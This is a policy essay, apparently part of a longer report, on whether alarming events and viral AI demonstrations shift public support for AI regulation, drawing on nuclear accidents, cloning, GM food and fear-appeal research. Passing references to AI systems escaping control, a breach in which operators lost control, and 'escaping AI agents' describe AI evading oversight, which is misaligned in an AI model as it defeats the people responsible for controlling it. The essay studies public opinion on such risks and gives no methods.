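The events of 1979 don't show whether people responded to the amount of coverage or to its content, because the commission's report was about a serious failure. Opposition could also have increased coverage, since Mazur himself argued that protests attract it. In the 1950s, President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme brought nuclear power much enthusiastic publicity, yet less than a quarter of the public opposed nuclear power in early polls.

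Gutteling (2005) points out in *Mazur's hypothesis on technology controversy and media* that Mazur had measured public reaction only indirectly, for example by the size of demonstrations or the number of threatening letters. Gutteling compared media content with public reactions in a single study and found no support for the hypothesis. That study was about biotechnology, so Mazur could still be right about reactors, but the result makes it risky to predict from a clip's view count alone that people will turn against AI.

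### *The Day After*

In November 1983, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on the United States and its aftermath. It's the closest nuclear equivalent of *Slaughterbots*. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, put its audience at more than 80 million, while Powell, in a University of Chicago master's thesis, gives 100 million. Both supporters and critics treated the film as an argument for a freeze on nuclear weapons, and many people expected it to change public attitudes.

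Crossen and colleagues ran national random telephone surveys on the evening of the broadcast, before and after the film. One of them, William Adams, found little change in opinion, according to a column from the Ethics and Public Policy Center (1987). He also found little change when he polled viewers before and after *Amerika*, a 1987 ABC series set in a United States under Soviet control. Before the series, 45% said the country spent too much on its military and 15% said it spent too little. Afterwards, 42% of those who watched said too much and 15% said too little.

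A survey on the night of the film has an important weakness. ABC and its critics had been publicising *The Day After* for weeks, and the National Education Association, a teachers' union, had urged parents not to let children watch it alone. Any increase in worry from this publicity would already have been present in the first survey that evening, so the comparison would have missed it.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, used an earlier baseline, surveying households two weeks before the broadcast and questioning the same people again afterwards. They also asked about outcomes that polls on defence policy leave out, including how much nuclear war was on people's minds and whether people thought their own political actions could help prevent it. They argued that reports of the opinion polls had given a misleading impression of the film's impact. Polls on policy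 can't rule out effects on these other outcomes. But this design can't fully isolate the film's effect, because being interviewed about nuclear war may make people pay more attention to the subject two weeks later.

The timing may also explain why the film changed so few policy views. Powell notes that Americans' expectations of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and were already declining when it was shown. Most viewers had lived with the threat for decades and had probably already made up their minds about the arms race. A film about an unfamiliar danger might change more views, as the makers of *Slaughterbots* hoped. *The Day After* isn't evidence about demand for safer power plants, because it concerned weapons, and the relevant policies were military spending and the freeze.

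### Fukushima and the countries that gave up nuclear power

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and several of its reactors melted down. *Media reporting and changes in public opinion after Fukushima* (Perko, Turcanu and Gennen, 2012) describes how support for nuclear power then fell in many countries. In the United States, 64% opposed new plants, up 11 points from 2008 but the same as in 2005. Fukushima had reversed a recent decline in opposition without pushing it to a new high, but the share strongly opposed had doubled from 23% to 47%.

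The accident made them less confident about safety, said 42% of Americans, the same share who had said Three Mile Island changed their opinion for the worse. Another 51% said it had made no difference. A majority, 53%, still called nuclear plants safe, but only people who considered them "very safe" generally wanted more (84%, compared with 33% of those who thought them "somewhat safe").

The Swiss evidence covers a longer period. Kristiansen, Bonfadelli and Kovic (2016), in *Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima*, cite a yearly survey in which worry about radioactive contamination rose from 5.1 to 5.7 on a ten-point scale between 2010 and 2011. In their own surveys, opinion of nuclear energy became only slightly more favourable between 2012 and 2014. Yet Swiss newspaper coverage of nuclear energy's benefits had returned to about its pre-accident level within a year. This fits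 poorly with the idea that opinion simply follows the news, although coverage of the dangers also stayed high.

Kristiansen and colleagues also describe research by the psychologists Vivianne Visschers and Michael Siegrist, who had survey data from before and after the accident. Trust strongly influenced how risky and how beneficial people thought nuclear power was, and those judgments influenced whether they accepted it. People saw more risk after the accident, but these relationships didn't appear to change, so people still seemed to weigh the risk against the benefits much as before. If reactions to AI work the same way, people will still care how useful AI is even after a serious accident.

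Belgium, Germany and Switzerland decided to phase out nuclear power after Fukushima, while the United States, Britain, Finland, China and India went on building or planning reactors. The first three had been leaning towards a phase-out for years. IEEE Spectrum listed them in 2001 as committed to gradual shutdown, and Germany's government of Social Democrats and Greens had already made an agreement with the power industry. These commitments weren't final, since Swiss companies applied to build new plants in 2008, and a narrow majority of voters in the canton of Bern backed one in February 2011. The accident seems to have settled debates that were still open, rather than changed the minds of governments that firmly supported nuclear power.

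National differences were just as large after the earlier accidents. Resources for the Future's *The Accident Heard Around the World* reports that Three Mile Island sharply increased opposition in Canada and Sweden but barely changed it in Japan and West Germany. In France, 97% of people had heard of the accident, 76% thought it serious or catastrophic, and only 13% believed their country was immune, but opposition to nuclear power continued to fall. According to research cited by Kristiansen and colleagues, Chernobyl had the largest and most lasting effects in countries that received more fallout and where more people had been undecided beforehand.

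Most of these polls measured acceptance of nuclear plants or support for building them, so they can't show whether Fukushima made people want stricter safety rules. Someone who had lost confidence in reactors might have wanted better regulation, no reactors at all, or both.

### Recovery without the end of dread

In Gallup's polling, American support for nuclear power fell from a peak of 62% in 2010 to 44% a few years after Fukushima. Gallup thought cheap oil and gas probably explained the drop better than fear of accidents. Support has since recovered strongly, and Bisconti, which asks its own question, reports that more than three-quarters of Americans favoured nuclear energy in 2024 for the fourth year in a row. Support was 85% among men and 70% among women, up 22 and 27 points since 1983.

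People may have changed their minds about nuclear power's benefits more than about its dangers. Polls reviewed by IEEE Spectrum found more support when questions mentioned an energy shortage or global warming. In 2013, Americans still rated nuclear power highest of 30 hazards for gut-level dread. A technology can evidently regain public support while still frightening people, if they think they need it.

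### How well does the comparison fit AI?

At Three Mile Island, as in the Hugging Face breach, the operators lost control, and the event seemed more alarming for what it revealed than for the harm it did. But almost all Americans knew about Three Mile Island within days, while most participants in the Engagious focus groups hadn't heard of the breach weeks after OpenAI disclosed it. People near the plant also had to decide whether to leave home. An AI incident would probably need to disrupt daily life to have a comparable effect on the public.

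The accidents are much weaker evidence about product showcases. The "Atoms for Peace" campaign is a closer match for the Seedance rooftop clip, since it promoted what a new technology could do. Opposition to nuclear power was low then, but the polls don't show whether the publicity kept it low.

Reactors also have fixed locations, so people can oppose one near their home. In this respect they resemble data centres more than chatbots, and opposition to local data centres has grown quickly. Knowing the benefits can counteract such opposition. Most people living near Oregon's Trojan reactor still approved of it after Three Mile Island, mainly because it produced power they needed, and Maine's voters voted against closing a plant that supplied cheap electricity in both 1980 and 1982. But the Office of Technology Assessment found that support near some other plants collapsed after 1979. Like the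 plants' neighbours, people who use AI every day may see its benefits and so have a reason to prefer safer systems to none.

People associated nuclear power with mass death before any reactor failed. Around 1980, about 40% of Americans believed a power plant could explode like an atomic bomb, which is physically impossible. AI has similar associations from films such as *The Terminator* and *Slaughterbots*, but not from a real event like Hiroshima, so an AI accident might not evoke such strong memories. But if Rosa is right that the arms race turned people against power plants in the early 1980s, news about military AI could make people more suspicious of civilian AI even without a new demonstration.

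Support for AI regulation also has less room to grow. Support for cutting back nuclear operations until there were stricter rules started at 40% and rose 26 points. In March 2026, 74% of Americans already said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, so the same increase would require everyone to agree.

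## What did vivid biotechnology events do to public support?

In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. She harmed nobody, but within days the American president had banned federal spending on human cloning, which dozens of countries later outlawed. Most viral AI demonstrations also show an ability without causing a disaster, so they resemble Dolly more than a reactor accident. However, there is little evidence that Dolly changed many minds about human cloning, which most people opposed in the earliest polls after the announcement. Genetically modified food had a larger measurable effect on opinion in Britain, where people's fear of it faded sooner than their doubts about its usefulness.

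### Dolly and the case against cloning people

Ian Wilmut's team created Dolly, a genetic copy of an adult sheep. They took the nucleus, which holds most of a cell's genes, from one of the adult's cells and put it into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. Human cloning had long belonged to science fiction, but it "abruptly seemed more plausible", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Bans U.S. Funds for Human Cloning Research*. Dolly was the only lamb born alive from 277 such eggs. People couldn't tell how many attempts had failed by looking at her, just as they can't with a polished AI clip.

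An ABC poll that month, listed by the Center for Genetics and Society, found that 87% of Americans thought human cloning should not be allowed. *Americans Oppose Idea of Human Cloning*, by Jones and Carroll, reports that 88% of respondents to another poll that year called it morally wrong. Opinion has hardly changed since. Gallup found that 88% called human cloning morally wrong in 2001 and 86% did in 2026. None of these polls was taken before the announcement, so we can't tell how much of the opposition Dolly caused. The announcement may only have prompted pollsters to ask about an objection that people already had.

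Physical danger was also a minor part of the objection to human cloning. In a February 2001 poll described by Jones and Carroll, about a third of the people who thought human cloning was a bad idea gave religious beliefs as their reason, 22% said it interfered with individuality, 22% feared questionable uses, and only 14% said the technology was very dangerous. Someone who thinks an act is wrong in itself has no reason to drop the objection when the technology becomes familiar or safer, which may help explain why opposition lasted so long. Much of the worry about AI concerns harm, and could fade if the harm doesn't happen.

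### Fast orders and a stalled law

On February 24, 1997, President Clinton asked his bioethics commission for a review within 90 days (Congressional Digest, *Recent Action on Human Cloning Legislation*, 1998). Eight days later he banned federal funding for human cloning and asked private researchers to observe a voluntary moratorium. He said that, as far as he knew, no government-funded researcher was trying to clone people, so the ban affected almost no one (White House, *Remarks by the President on Cloning*, 1997). He added that biotechnology companies seemed glad to cooperate, and their trade association endorsed the moratorium in a letter on March 27 (BIO, *Support of Voluntary Moratorium*, 1997).

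Congress also responded quickly. A Republican congressman introduced a bill against human cloning within days of the news, and many other bills followed. But the United States still had no federal ban by the mid-2010s, and The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*, a history by opponents of cloning, explains why. Nearly all the politicians involved wanted to stop anyone from cloning a baby. They disagreed about whether to let scientists create cloned embryos for medical research. The House of Representatives passed a ban on both in 2001, by 265 votes to 162, and again in 2003, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2007 the House rejected a bill that would have banned only the cloning of babies, by 213 votes to 204.

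The public was much less united about cloning for research than about cloning to produce babies, and its answers depended on the wording. In November 2001, 54% of Americans supported cloning "designed to aid medical research that might find treatment for diseases", according to Jones and Carroll. But when Gallup asked in 2002 about cloning human embryos for medical research, only 34% were in favour, although research cloning normally involves making embryos. Both sides in Congress could therefore claim public support.

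Other governments went further. Britain banned the cloning of babies in 2001, the same week a proposed six-month moratorium on embryo cloning failed in the US Senate. Britain had avoided the American deadlock by allowing research cloning under regulation. By 2005, according to The New Atlantis, more than 30 countries had banned all human cloning, and 84 had backed a United Nations declaration against it. In the United States, seven states banned all human cloning and ten banned only cloning to produce children. The Food and Drug Administration claimed authority over attempts to clone a person and said it would refuse permission on safety grounds.

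Even when almost nine in ten people agree that an act is wrong, legislators can fail to ban it if they can't agree on what the ban should cover. A similar dispute could delay an AI law if, for example, most voters want companies to test dangerous systems but politicians argue for years over which systems count as dangerous.

### Did the alarm spread to other genetic research?

Opposition to cloning people did not become opposition to genetics in general. *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (Gaskell, 2000) reports that nearly three years after Dolly, Europeans supported cloning human cells and tissues but opposed cloning animals. Americans made similar distinctions. In a 2002 Gallup poll, 59% favoured cloning organs for transplants, while 90% opposed cloning designed to produce a birth. People seem to have judged each use by its purpose, even though the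 same technique might serve several purposes.

In January 2018, Chinese scientists reported that they had cloned two monkeys with techniques similar to Wilmut's. Gallup's *In the News* noted that this was the first such success in primates and raised the possibility of using the method on humans. Still, the share of Americans who found animal cloning morally acceptable rose from 32% in May 2017 to 40% in May 2018, the highest figure in 25 Gallup readings since 2001. Acceptance of human cloning rose from 14% to 16%, also a record, but the increase was well within sampling error.

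By May 2019, acceptance of animal cloning had fallen back to 31%. The cloned monkeys may have impressed people for a few months, or Gallup may have drawn an unusual sample in 2018, which would explain both the rise and the fall. Either way, these figures are no evidence that people become more hostile to a feared ability when it comes a step closer.

### The gene-edited babies of 2018

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. Unlike Dolly's creators, he had experimented on people, who would live with any mistakes. Scientists around the world, including more than a hundred in China, condemned the experiment as reckless and medically unnecessary, since doctors already had safer ways to protect the girls from infection.

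Chinese guidelines already prohibited He Jiankui's experiment but carried no clear criminal penalty. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. The government then changed the criminal law, and since March 2021 anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo can go to prison. There is no sign that the government was responding to Chinese public opinion. Expert condemnation and international embarrassment are at least equally plausible causes, so the case shows that a vivid event can lead to strict rules without first changing what most people want.

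American support for gene editing seems to have survived the scandal over He Jiankui's gene-edited babies. People could condemn his experiment and still want the treatment he claimed to be developing. In spring 2018, 72% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that changing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease present at birth would be appropriate. In December, a few weeks after He's announcement, about seven in ten told AP-NORC that they favoured gene editing to prevent an incurable or fatal inherited disease. A similar share opposed using it to make children more intelligent. Support clearly did not collapse, though the polls could have missed a moderate drop because they asked different questions.

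### Modified food in Britain

Genetically modified (GM) food differed from cloning because shoppers might eat it without knowing. In Britain, the argument intensified after 22 scientists wrote to the *Guardian* on February 12, 1999, in defence of Arpad Pusztai, a researcher who had said that modified potatoes harmed rats. Durant and Lindsey (2000) studied the coverage for the UK Parliament and found that it peaked in mid-February. For seven to ten days, GM food made the front pages and led radio and television news.

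Frewer, Miles and Marsh (2002), in *The media and genetically modified foods*, had surveyed people's attitudes before this burst of reporting, and did so again during it and afterwards. This gave them something that researchers of alarm rarely have, a baseline from before anyone knew that a controversy was coming. They tracked three things:

- Perceived risk rose as coverage of the risks increased, then fell as coverage declined.
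- Perceived benefit fell and did not recover.
- Trust in the institutions that regulate food did not change.

Frewer and colleagues call the drop in perceived benefit permanent, but their survey followed people for a limited time. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes the same result more cautiously, as a drop that lasted at least a year. By 2003, 45% of Britons in a survey reported in Ipsos' *GM Food* agreed that GM crops could benefit consumers in future, and 56% agreed that they could benefit people in developing countries. But these questions were about possible benefits, and someone might agree with them while seeing no use for the products already on sale.

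The study had no comparison group that missed the news, so other events in those months could have contributed. But perceived risk rose and fell with coverage, which makes coincidence less likely than if it had only jumped once. The pattern also fits the social amplification framework's idea that the same channels can both strengthen and weaken a public reaction. Frewer and colleagues thought the framework was most useful when people hear about a seemingly new hazard during a crisis, which is roughly how the public learns of an AI incident.

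Perceived benefit stayed down after the fear had passed, possibly because shoppers had few reasons to revise their opinion. The first GM crops mostly helped farmers control weeds and insects, and shoppers could easily give up a tomato purée that cost a few pence less. A person who sees no benefit in a product may refuse it even if the risk seems tiny, and reassuring them about safety won't help.

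The lasting change could matter more for policy than the temporary one. Take the earlier illustrative effects on support for rules, 0.59 for perceived risk and −0.2 for perceived benefit. If alarming news raises perceived risk by 0.3 standard deviations and lowers perceived benefit by 0.3, support rises by

(0.59 × 0.3) + (−0.2 × −0.3) ≈ 0.18 + 0.06 = 0.24.

When perceived risk returns to its starting level, only the 0.06 remains, a quarter of the original effect. A poll taken during the crisis would have greatly overstated the lasting demand for rules, and one taken a year later would have missed the remaining effect if it covered only perceived risk. Frewer and colleagues didn't measure support for regulation, so the calculation assumes that perceived benefit affects that support, which is uncertain for AI.

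Opposition to GM food in Britain was also weaker than the headlines suggested. In the 2003 survey, 36% opposed it, 13% supported it, and 39% did neither. But 85% thought people didn't know enough about its long-term health effects. Most Britons therefore considered the technology poorly understood, which is one mark of a novel risk, but many of them did not oppose it.

### Why Europe and America parted ways

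The European Union stopped approving new GM products in 1999 because enough member governments refused to let approvals through. No law required this moratorium. The Wilson Quarterly's *Regulating 'Frankenfoods'* notes that five of the 15 governments then in the EU still opposed lifting it even after officials had proposed stricter rules. The moratorium ended in 2004, when the EU approved a modified sweetcorn.

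According to *Biotechnology and the European public*, the November 1999 Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, found that Europeans had become increasingly opposed to GM food but still supported medical and environmental uses of biotechnology. *Mass media framing of biotechnology* (Marks et al., 2007) describes earlier research that found a similar split in newspapers, whose coverage was favourable to medical biotechnology but became more negative about agricultural biotechnology in the late 1990s. This coverage may have shaped public opinion or followed it.

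American consumers accepted moving genes between plants much more readily than French consumers did. In surveys cited in *Is biotechnology (more) acceptable when it enables a reduction in phytosanitary treatments*, 53% to 77% of Americans accepted it, depending on the kind of transfer, compared with 18% to 38% of French respondents. The article attributes much of the difference between countries to a "trust gap", since people who trust scientists, public authorities and manufacturers accept GM food more readily.

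European regulators had given people reasons to distrust them. *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops* describes how hospitals in several countries gave patients blood contaminated with HIV, and how courts later convicted officials in Western Europe and Japan. In 1996, when American farmers were first planting GM crops commercially, the British government admitted that mad cow disease might be linked to a fatal brain disease in humans. The policy scholar Moore, whose argument is summarised in the Wilson Quarterly, says such events explain much of Europe's resistance to GM crops, even though they had nothing to do with genetic engineering. *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* similarly attributes the difference between Europe and the United States to changes in how Europeans handled risk generally, rather than to anything about the crops.

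This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Contaminated blood reached American patients too. And if distrust of regulators drove the British reaction in 1999, it is a little surprising that trust didn't fall further during the controversy. Perhaps mad cow disease had already lowered it. A survey that starts in the late 1990s can't show that earlier loss, but the loss could still have affected how people interpreted new events. Similarly, the effect of an AI incident may depend on how much the public already distrusts technology companies for unrelated reasons, such as their record on privacy.

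American farmers also had a stake in the technology before the argument began. Issues in Science and Technology's *More than a Food Fight* reports that GM seed soon accounted for over half of the country's soybeans and more than 70% of its cotton. Farmers worldwide planted 4 million acres of GM crops in 1996 and over 100 million in 2000. A moratorium in the United States would have taken away a product that farmers were already using, whereas in Europe it mainly kept a new product out.

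### Europe loosens its rules

The EU replaced the moratorium with strict regulation under a 2001 law that requires a risk assessment, authorisation and labels. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the law also covered plants made with newer gene-editing methods, even if the editing added no foreign genes. The European Commission proposed different rules in 2023, and the EU adopted them on June 17, 2026. They entered into force on July 16 but will apply only from July 17, 2028.

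The new law divides edited plants into two categories, according to the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026). Regulators will treat a plant like a conventional one once they verify that it has only a few changes, of a kind conventional breeding could have produced. Plants with more complex changes stay under the old GMO rules, as do plants that tolerate herbicides or produce their own insecticide, the traits that made the first GM crops controversial.

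ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) reports that a coalition of 30 farming and food organisations welcomed the law after more than eight years of negotiation. Critics complained in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) that Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. Supporters emphasised drought, pests and competition from abroad, so they were offering benefits that many Europeans had not seen in 1999. But the strict rules adopted during a period of alarm had by then lasted a quarter of a century without a disaster to renew that alarm, and they will continue to cover older kinds of GM crops. Once such rules exist, opponents of change need only block a new law, which is easier than passing one.

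### When scientists raised the alarm themselves

In the 1970s, biologists learned to splice together DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Most people had never heard of it in 1974, when a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments because nobody knew whether the altered microbes could spread disease. Scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions matched to the danger. The US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into guidelines for federally funded laboratories in 1976.

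Public controversy followed the scientists' warning. That summer, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. Congress considered several bills to regulate the research nationwide but passed none, and from 1978 the National Institutes of Health relaxed its guidelines as experience suggested that the dangers were smaller than Berg's group had feared. By acting early, the scientists got precautions in place without waiting for an accident, but they may also have persuaded Congress that no law was necessary. AI developers who call for restraint could have both effects, although Berg and his colleagues were mostly academics and had far less money at stake.

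### Which events left rules behind?

The cases differ in ways that help explain why some produced firm prohibitions and others produced compromises or nothing.

| Activity | Is the act easy to define? | Did experts want it stopped? | Who would lose from a ban? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning a baby | Yes | Nearly all | Almost nobody | Bans in many countries, but no US federal law |
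| Cloning embryos for research | Yes | No, divided | Scientists, and patients hoping for cures | Bans in some countries, permission in others |
| Implanting edited embryos | Yes | Nearly all, for now | Very few families | Criminal law in China |
| Selling GM food in Europe | Less so | No, divided | Few farmers | Moratorium, then strict rules, now partly relaxed |
| Growing GM crops in the United States | Less so | No, divided | Many farmers | No comparable moratorium |
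| Early recombinant DNA research | Partly | Temporarily, for some experiments | Scientists | Guidelines, later relaxed |

The firmest rules covered acts that lawmakers could describe in a sentence, that most experts opposed, and that hardly anyone already relied on. European GM food is the exception, since the EU kept strict rules for decades even though experts disagreed and the products varied widely. But as with human cloning, few people stood to lose from the rules, and this distinguishes Europe from the United States better than expert opinion does. The pattern is worth testing, since it rests on only a handful of cases.

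AI as a whole fits the pattern badly because companies and ordinary people already use it, experts disagree about its dangers, and people would argue over what a law against "dangerous AI" covers. Particular acts fit it better. For example, few users would lose anything if regulators banned companies from testing a model's hacking skills on an internet-connected computer. A demonstration that draws attention to such an act might therefore lead to a lasting rule more easily than one that makes people uneasy about AI in general, even if both frighten the same number of viewers.

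## When can a demonstration lower support for oversight?

No known study shows that a viral demonstration makes people less willing to regulate AI. The closest results come from experiments by Battiston and colleagues and by Brodeur and colleagues, in which messages that made AI look useful lowered support slightly at most. A frightening demonstration could also lower support if people got used to such demonstrations, stopped believing them, decided that nothing could be done, or wanted their own country to build the most powerful AI. There are signs of all these reactions to AI, but people who have them mostly still want regulation.

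Unchanged support can be mistaken for lower support. If 70% of people favour a rule before a clip spreads and 70% favour it afterwards, the clip neither raised nor lowered overall support. If support rises to 76% and then returns to 70%, the clip had a temporary effect. A pollster who first asked at the peak would record a six-point fall and might wrongly conclude that the clip had backfired.

### Getting used to it

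Habituation means that people react less strongly to something the more often they encounter it. Convincing AI film clips were news at first, but may no longer be by the hundredth. If alarm depends partly on surprise, each new demonstration should add less alarm.

The best measurements of how quickly surprise fades come from tweets about the weather. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) used 2.18 billion tweets posted in the United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They compared the number of tweets about weather in each county each week with the county's temperatures since 1981. People tweeted more when the weather was unusual for the place and season. But after more than five years in a row of unusual cold at the same time of year, people no longer tweeted more about it. They seemed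 to judge the weather against that of two to eight years earlier, with the most recent of those years counting most.

People can miss a large change if they compare the present only with the recent past. Suppose temperatures rise by 0.05°C a year and people compare today with four years ago. The weather will seem 0.2°C too warm (0.05 × 4), whether the total warming so far is one degree or five. Similarly, steady progress in AI would seem equally surprising every year, however far it had gone, and only faster progress would seem more surprising. Nobody has measured how far back people look when they judge AI, but it may be a much shorter time than for weather.

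Moore and colleagues also scored the mood of tweets that didn't mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still worsened people's mood after five to ten years of exposure, long after people had stopped commenting on them. Nuclear power likewise became familiar to Americans but remained the hazard they dreaded most. So people might stop sharing AI clips and still be afraid of AI. As Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* points out, the tweets don't show whether people's beliefs about climate change shifted, let alone their views on climate policy.

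Polls on AI fit habituation until 2025 and then contradict it, because opinion worsened while people were seeing more AI than ever. The share of Americans who said AI did more harm than good fell between 2023 and 2025, then rebounded. According to Gallup, the share who trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly rose gradually for two years to 31% in 2025, then slipped to 27% in 2026.

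Heavy AI users show no sign of losing interest in regulation. If exposure wore down support for rules, we would expect to see it first in this group. The share of heavy users who told the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) that the government had done too little to regulate AI was 60% in February and March and 63% in the summer. Sampling error alone could produce that change, so we can't conclude that their support rose.

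Habituation probably explains why some alarm fades, and it should make the tenth escape of an AI system less shocking than the first. It would lower support below its starting point only if it also led people to accept dangers they would once have wanted to prevent. This is conceivable, but it is an inference from the weather study, and nobody has observed it in attitudes toward AI regulation.

### Not believing it

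In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model was too dangerous to release. Entrepreneur reports that the model had found thousands of serious security vulnerabilities and that Anthropic gave access to only about 40 companies. Critics, including President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, accused the company of using safety warnings as marketing. Two months later, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, just over a week after confidentially filing for a stock market listing. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus wrote that the world had not ended, that Anthropic's valuation had risen sharply after the warning, and that anyone willing to pay could now use the technology that was supposedly too dangerous to release.

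The release doesn't prove the warning was false, because Anthropic had added safeguards to the public model and still offered Claude Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. But someone who heard "too dangerous" in April and saw an advertisement in June could easily miss those precautions.

Critics call this kind of warning "criti-hype", which Ioan Marc Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, defines as hyperbolic self-criticism that promotes the power of a technology. Jones argues that companies have predicted disasters for years, that none has happened, and that the public is growing suspicious. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that the warnings also have a financial motive, because a machine powerful enough to destroy everyone is also worth a huge share of society's resources. Serazio (2026) makes much the same case in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a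 savvy sales pitch*. By September the suspicion was common enough that an expert briefing from SMC Spain, *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026), considered whether the warnings were just a marketing campaign.

The other side replies that a danger can be real even if the person describing it stands to profit. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, treats stories of escaping AI agents as a way to win press coverage and impress investors. The day before, the same outlet had published an essay by the AI researcher Nate Soares arguing that the threat is real. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) suggests that executives may be honest, and notes that their warnings could backfire by leading voters to demand regulation. Some evidence, such as Hugging Face's report of the break-in to its systems, also doesn't depend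 on a company's word about its own product.

How much should suspicion change what people believe? Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and then its maker warns that it is. She believes that the company would issue such a warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 45% of the time if it weren't. By Bayes' theorem, her estimate should rise to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.45) ≈ 0.33.

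If she is a complete cynic and thinks the company would issue the warning 90% of the time either way, the result is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.2.

The cynic learns nothing from the warning, so her estimate doesn't change. It would fall only if she thought companies warned more often about harmless models than about dangerous ones, perhaps because a company with a dangerous model would keep quiet. Someone who first believed the warning and later decided it was publicity would go from 33% back to 20%. The more lasting harm may be that she will ignore the next warning even if it is true.

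People can also disbelieve a company's warning and still distrust the company. Marx considers the companies the greater threat, and Jones writes about everyday harms such as copyright theft. Conservatives in the July focus groups backed the proposed policies even though the executives' warnings hadn't convinced them. Some people take the warnings as a confession. One respondent quoted in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) wrote that "AI was a mistake, and the creators of it have said so themselves."

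Many commentators suspect hype, but there is no evidence that this suspicion has lowered support for AI rules. A survey experiment could test whether it does by showing all participants the Seedance rooftop clip and telling a random half that it was apparently based on green-screen footage. For now, it seems most likely that an alarming demonstration does not change support for regulation among people who disbelieve it.

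### Fear without a remedy

Psychologists who study fear appeals, mostly in health campaigns, distinguish two parts of a frightening message. The threat is how bad the harm could be and how likely it is to happen to the audience. The efficacy is the assurance that a recommended action would prevent the harm and that people can take it. According to the extended parallel process model, people ignore the message if they see no serious threat. If they do see one, they consider whether the recommended action would protect them, and they are inclined to take it if they think it would. Otherwise, they may try to get rid of the fear by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or dismissing whoever raised it.

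An alarming AI clip usually presents a threat without a remedy. In the strong version of the theory, such a message backfires and leaves people less willing to act than if they had never seen it. In the weak version, it is just less effective than a message that includes a remedy.

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues tested both versions in *Appealing to Fear* (2015) by combining 248 samples totalling 27,372 participants. The table gives the average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean people moved towards what the message recommended.

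| Messages | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 |
| With an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Without an efficacy statement | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Recommending a one-time action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Recommending a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |
| On the environment or society | 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.45 |
| Highly frightening, compared with moderately frightening | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 |

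Fear appeals without a remedy worked about half as well as those with one, but they still worked. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message, action or audience for which fear appeals reliably backfired. Raising fear beyond a moderate level made no detectable difference, so a horrifying clip may be no more effective than a worrying one.

These averages hide a lot of variation. In one study of smokers, a threatening message had no effect when paired with a weak efficacy message (−0.01) and a large effect when paired with a strong one (0.81). *Appealing to Fear* also compares messages from different studies, and those with a remedy may have differed in other ways. *Threatening communication*, a stricter analysis, included six studies, all of which varied both threat and efficacy and measured behaviour. In those studies, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (0.31). Six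 studies are very few, but even this more pessimistic result predicts that fear without a remedy will do nothing, not that it will do harm.

These studies are only indirect evidence about AI regulation. Only 13 of the 248 samples concerned the environment or society, and most of the others concerned health, where a person can act alone. A testing requirement depends on government, so a citizen has to believe that the rule would work, that the government would enforce it and that her own support makes a difference. But telling a pollster that one favours a rule takes no effort, so feeling helpless may reduce action before it reduces stated support.

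CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports that majorities of every age group, of Democrats and of independents expect government policy to fail to ensure appropriate use. Alarming messages could deepen this doubt, just as the articles about catastrophe may have lowered confidence in safety testing.

Studies have also found resignation, the feeling that AI will advance whatever anyone does. Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson (2026), in *Risk Denial in the Age of AI*, interviewed 13 people from fields such as finance and public administration and had them imagine a cyberattack that disrupted essential services. Many felt powerless and saw the rise of AI as inevitable. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026) found the same attitude in discussions of medical AI, where some contributors called adoption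 inevitable and focused more on adapting to the risks than on reducing them. Resignation was one of four attitudes in those discussions, and some of the others included support for stronger safeguards.

But people who feel resigned can still want rules. The need for regulation was a main theme in Meier and colleagues' interviews, although a convenience sample of 13 people can't show how common this combination is. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) is more informative, though the institute campaigns for strict rules. Half of Americans expected companies to develop expert-level AI with minimal safeguards, and most expected superhuman AI to arrive eventually, yet nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development.

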